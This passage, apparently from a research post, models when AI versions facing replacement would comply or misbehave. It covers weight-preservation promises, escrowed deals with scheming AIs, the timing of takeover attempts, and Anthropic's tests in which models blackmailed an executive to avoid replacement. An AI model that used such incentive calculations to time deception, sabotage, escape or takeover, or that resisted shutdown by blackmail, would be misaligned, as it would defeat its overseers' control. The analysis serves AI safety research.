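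This helps most with single instances. If an overseer can catch an instance only in a review after its run, the condition reduces to κW ≥ gL. An instance that expects to last an hour then complies if it has four hours' stake to lose and the review is certain to find misconduct. If the review finds only a tenth of cases, the instance needs 40 hours' stake.

A large enough W also removes the period before a known retirement date in which misconduct pays. With κ = 0, misconduct on the last day brings g and risks W at the rate 1/D, so W must be at least gD, which is 120 days' stake for a 30-day lag. With κ = 1, a version that misbehaves at all is sure to lose W. The most it can gain in return, by misbehaving for the last 1.6 lags, is

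D · (g − k · ln(1 + g/k)),

or about 72 days' stake for the same lag. A version with more than that to lose complies until it retires. An overseer who knows this has no reason to withdraw trust early, so the unravelling never begins.

When misconduct brings only a one-time gain, a version without W can lose at most kL, the value of its remaining life, however fast detection is. Adding W raises that limit. With a 60-day life and a 90-day lag, the expected loss from a single act is 24 days' stake without W. A W of 120 days' stake raises it to 72 if κ = 0 and to 144 if κ = 1.

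### Promises to keep the weights

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model when retiring it and to record any preferences the model has about future models.

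Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences. It tried the procedure on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a trial support page for those users.

The promise of preservation does not depend on how a model has behaved. If preservation is worth X to a version, the version gets X whether it complies or misbehaves, so X cancels when it compares the two. The promise therefore adds nothing to W, although it does leave the version a possible future.

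A developer that keeps the weights can still create W later. The forum post *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* (yass, 2024) argues that storing every copy of a potentially powerful AI lets people reward its cooperation later, by whatever amount they decide it deserved. Deleting misaligned AIs, by contrast, gives them more reason to attempt deception and escape, even at great risk of exposure.

A developer could raise W by deleting only the models it caught misbehaving. This might restrain a version that has not yet misbehaved. But a version that is already hiding something, and expects the developer to find it one day, has no clean record to protect. For that version, yass's objection is convincing, because the threat of deletion makes escape more attractive to it without giving it a reason to start behaving well.

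An unconditional promise of storage can also make a version less inclined to resist replacement. Suppose a version values staying in service indefinitely at 1,000 days' stake, and being stored with a chance of running again at 600. Preventing replacement is then worth 1,000 if replacement means deletion, but only 400 if it means storage. One of Anthropic's reasons for the policy is similar. In its tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

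Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* notes that this may tie the models' fortunes to Anthropic's, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for somebody else to take over the weights if it fails. Without such an arrangement, a version that wants its weights kept has some reason to avoid misconduct that could ruin the company. This stake is small, since few acts by one version would ruin the company, and the suggested arrangement would remove it.

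### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model on the Claude website, and others can request access through the API. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it would like to keep exploring subjects it cared about and sharing its reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to publish an essay by the model every week for at least three months. Staff review the essays and can veto them, but don't edit them.

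Whether this gives later versions something to lose depends on why Anthropic chose Opus 3. The company cites the model's honesty, emotional sensitivity, distinctive character and popularity with users and researchers, and says it was Anthropic's most aligned model when it came out in March 2024. A later version could reasonably conclude that good conduct improves its chances of similar treatment. But Anthropic says it isn't committing to do the same for every model, and the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

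A slightly better chance of continued access isn't worth much. If a clean record raises that chance by 10 percentage points, the access would have to last 1,200 days, and be as valuable to the version as full service, for the increase to be worth 120 days of full service. Opus 3 now has a much smaller role than it had as a current model, so a version that values being used would need access for far longer.

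Opus 3 also said that it was at peace with its retirement but hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. If this reflects what the model wants, its successors' character matters more to it than remaining available itself. Anthropic warns that interview answers can depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the company and believes the interview is genuine. A model trained on human writing about death and legacy might also say such things without having any lasting preference.

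### Payment held in escrow

Redwood Research's 2025 proposal *Making deals with early schemers* comes closest to creating W deliberately. It concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are not yet capable enough to have a good chance of taking control. The developer would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws it knows of, and reveal how it could evade oversight.

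AIs can't make legally enforceable contracts, so the foundation's trustees would act for them. The AI and the trustees would decide together how to use the money, for example to support a cause the AI favours or to run copies of it later. The developer might release some of the money early if it could verify part of the AI's cooperation. The rest would stay invested in escrow until conditions were stable enough for somebody to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

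The delay is meant to raise κ. Redwood Research expects future investigators to have much more capable AIs that they trust, and tools for reading an AI's motives directly from its weights. With these, they could establish whether an old model had sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas. But they would need the model's weights and the records. They could not read a log that the model had successfully deleted, although its weights might still reveal the intention.

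Redwood Research says that delayed payment fails for an AI with a high discount rate. This is true if the AI values later rewards less simply because they come later, but not if it discounts them only because it might be replaced. In the second case, a version may put little weight on permissions granted next year, which it may not be there to use, but it can still put full weight on a donation made next year, as long as it cares about what the money will do.

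An offer of escrow could show why an AI discounts future rewards. If the AI ignored permissions promised for next year but chose a slightly larger donation next year over a smaller one now, it would be discounting because it expects to be replaced.

Even modest impatience greatly reduces the value of a payment delayed as long as Redwood Research envisions. An AI that values next week's payoffs at 99.5% of this week's gives only 7% weight to a payment ten years after its replacement. For that payment to be worth 120 days' stake when the version is replaced, it would have to be worth about 1,600 days' stake when it arrived. Investment returns would offset some of this discounting, but offsetting all of it would take a return of about 30% a year.

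The amount of resources the developer needs to provide W depends on what the AI wants. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* calls an agent concave if a small amount of resources and protection gives it most of the utility it could ever have. The developer can therefore offer such an agent enough to secure its cooperation without giving up much. An AI that wants as many copies of some object as possible would require much more, because it values each further unit of resources as much as the last.

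*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers wants such as reward, approval and continued existence. If a developer satisfied these wants regardless of what the AI did, W would stay the same, but the temptation might fall. For example, an AI that cheats for a high score has less reason to do so if it already has all the reward it wants.

Redwood Research also sees a risk of models accepting deals they can't keep. A model might agree to a deal in one conversation and have no memory of it in the next. The developer could add a summary to later prompts, but Redwood Research thinks training the model on documents about the deal would probably work better. Another model might falsely claim to have been scheming. Redwood Research would therefore pay only AIs that had actually been scheming and could help. Until investigators can tell the difference, this gives a harmless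 AI a reason to pretend it was dangerous.

### Whether a version would believe the promise

If a version thinks the developer will keep its promise with probability p, a promised W is worth only pW to it. In the example that needs a stake of 120 days, a version that gives the promise a 25% chance would need an offer of 480 days. Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer may reduce trust. If doubling the offer halves the version's confidence, the developer gains nothing.

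A version has good reasons to doubt that it will be paid. It will be out of service when payment is due, so it can't complain or retaliate. Researchers also sometimes train models on invented facts and put false statements in prompts. Negotiating is risky for the AI too, because the developer has a record of what it revealed and the AI by default keeps no memory of the conversation.

Redwood Research suggests several remedies. A developer could put money into an endowment before it makes any offer. It could also start with deals that pay immediately, to build a record of keeping its word. Developers might agree never to lie to a model when the prompt contains a special marker that only they can produce. The marker would help only if the model had reason to believe nobody had ever misused it.

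Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, acknowledges asking Claude to trust Anthropic's good intentions. In return, Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning, seek Claude's views on important decisions that concern the model, and "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". The added autonomy depends on conduct, so it could contribute to W. But it probably benefits later Claude models more than the one that earned the trust, so after replacement it matters only to a version that cares about its successors. Anthropic also words several of the obligations as things it will try to do and gives no amounts or dates, so a version would find it hard to say when Anthropic had broken them.

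Publicity makes such statements somewhat more credible because, as Tessera and Janus argue, each new model learns how the developer treated earlier ones. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that nobody can cleanly filter discussion of the constitution out of the training data, so later versions of Claude would know if Anthropic changed it. But this protects a retired version only against breaches that become public. Outsiders would probably not notice if a developer lost a set of weights or misjudged an old model's conduct.

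### The dispute over withdrawal as a penalty

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face. It "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the unreleased model that had taken part, which it described as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. It announced no such step for GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that was also involved.

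Some people on social media suggested that future agents would learn a dark lesson from this. They were referring to a parable in which lateness and treason both carry the death penalty, so anyone who is already late may as well rebel. In the model, a version that has lost both its stake and W is in the same position. It has nothing left to lose, so any temptation is enough to sway it, however small.

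*Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* replies that agents caught cheating on tests are not in that position. The post argues that developers soon retire nearly every model anyway, and that OpenAI did not delete the weights. If a model cares about what happens in the world, nearly everything it could hope for lies in futures where people don't accidentally build a misaligned superintelligence, provided somebody still has its weights then.

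The argument gives a withdrawn model good reason not to feel desperate, but it also implies that withdrawal deters very little. If developers will store the weights whatever the model does, its hopes for the distant future don't depend on its record, and W is zero. Such a model has a reason not to make a catastrophe more likely, but cheating on a test of cyber skills hardly changes that likelihood, so it can cheat with little risk to the futures it cares about.

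Redwood Research considers an AI with more to lose from replacement, an early schemer that should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. It can keep influence over the future only if a successor gains power and is willing to further the older AI's goals.

An AI could still get some of what it wants through its successor after it is replaced, though Redwood Research finds none of the ways this could happen very promising. The successor might have similar goals by chance, but this doesn't help an AI that cares about itself in particular. The older AI could try to shape its successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret and succeed where the developer had failed. It could also weaken the developer's security and hope that a later AI would reward it, which Redwood Research compares to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the attackers will reward you. The older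 AI can't agree on terms with a later AI in advance, but the developer can already make it an offer.

If a version expects its successor to reward it for sabotage, the expected reward reduces W. With a promised W of 120 and an expected reward of 50, only 70 is left to deter the version.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, has argued that an AI might attempt a takeover earlier because newer models with different preferences might replace it, even though waiting could improve its chances. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of success now and would have a 3% chance in six months if it were still in service. With an expected life of 400 days, it has a 63% chance of lasting that long, so waiting gives it a 1.9% chance overall. With an expected life of 60 days, waiting gives it only about a 0.1% chance, so trying now is the better option. Faster replacement could therefore lead to more attempts,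 each with a smaller chance of success.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different AIs. A research prototype that would have run for only a few more weeks, and has no plan that requires it to stay in service, loses little by being withdrawn, while an AI that wants power for itself and expects its successors to want something else loses much more. A deal could still attract the second AI. Redwood Research counts an AI as early if its chance of gaining significant control of the future is no more than about 1%. An AI with a 1% chance that trusted the developer completely would prefer any deal worth more than 1% of what it could gain by taking control. If it saw only a 25% chance that the developer would keep its promise, the deal would have to be worth more than 4%.

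### Tests in which a model faces replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested how 16 models from several developers behave when they face replacement. Each model played Alex, an AI that monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace Alex that day and was having an affair.

Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only option left. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the chief executive was unreachable. Anthropic had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. The models wrote out their reasoning before they acted, and Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each.

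In one condition, Anthropic instructed the model to serve American interests, and the planned successor had opposing goals. In another, the model had no instructed goal and no disagreement with the company, and the emails said the successor had exactly the same priorities but performed better. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted blackmail.

| Model | Replacement threat and goal conflict | Replacement threat only |
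|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |

Averaged over all 16 models, the rate was 62% with both pressures and 33% with the threat alone. With neither, no model attempted blackmail.

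The condition without a goal conflict matters most here, because a version that cares only about its goals should lose little when a successor with the same goals takes over. GPT-4.1's results fit that description, but Claude Opus 4's don't, at least on the surface. However, some models did not believe the assurance about the successor, and one objected that it "cannot be verified". Others hardly considered the successor and reasoned that their shutdown must be bad because they had served the company well. A few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes, including a real inclination to self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the setup.

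These models doubted a plain statement in a company email about what would follow their replacement because they couldn't verify it. They might doubt a promise of later payment, such as an offer of escrow, for the same reason.

Newer models from two of the developers misbehave far less often. A 2026 replication tested 22 models from nine developers, with five sets of instructions and up to three scenarios. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in 0–1% of runs under every set of instructions, including one in which they were told that no human would review their actions. But DeepSeek V3.2 attempted blackmail in 94% of baseline runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%. The low rates come from the version of the test with both pressures, which had produced more blackmail in 2025 than the threat alone.

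The newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In the replication, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test. In the 2025 experiments, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated it was a test. Good results in this scenario don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0%, but in Anthropic's cyber evaluations it kept attacking a real company's systems after recognising they were real.

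High blackmail rates in these tests can't show that models misbehave more when they have little time left, because blackmail could prevent the replacement. In the running model, replacement comes regardless of conduct, and a version misbehaves because it gives little weight to what follows. In Anthropic's scenario, a model that gave no weight to the future would have had no reason to resist replacement. Blackmail that succeeds with probability s and gains the model another L days in service is worth s · kL, which rises with the value of a longer life. An agent that discounts heavily should therefore resist replacement less than a patient one.

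A test of discounting would have to make replacement unavoidable and give the model a chance to gain from misconduct before it is replaced. Researchers could tell the model in some runs that it had a day left and in others a year, and keep everything else the same. To measure the effect of W, they could also tell the model in half of the runs that someone would examine its records after its replacement and fund a cause of its choice only if they found nothing wrong.
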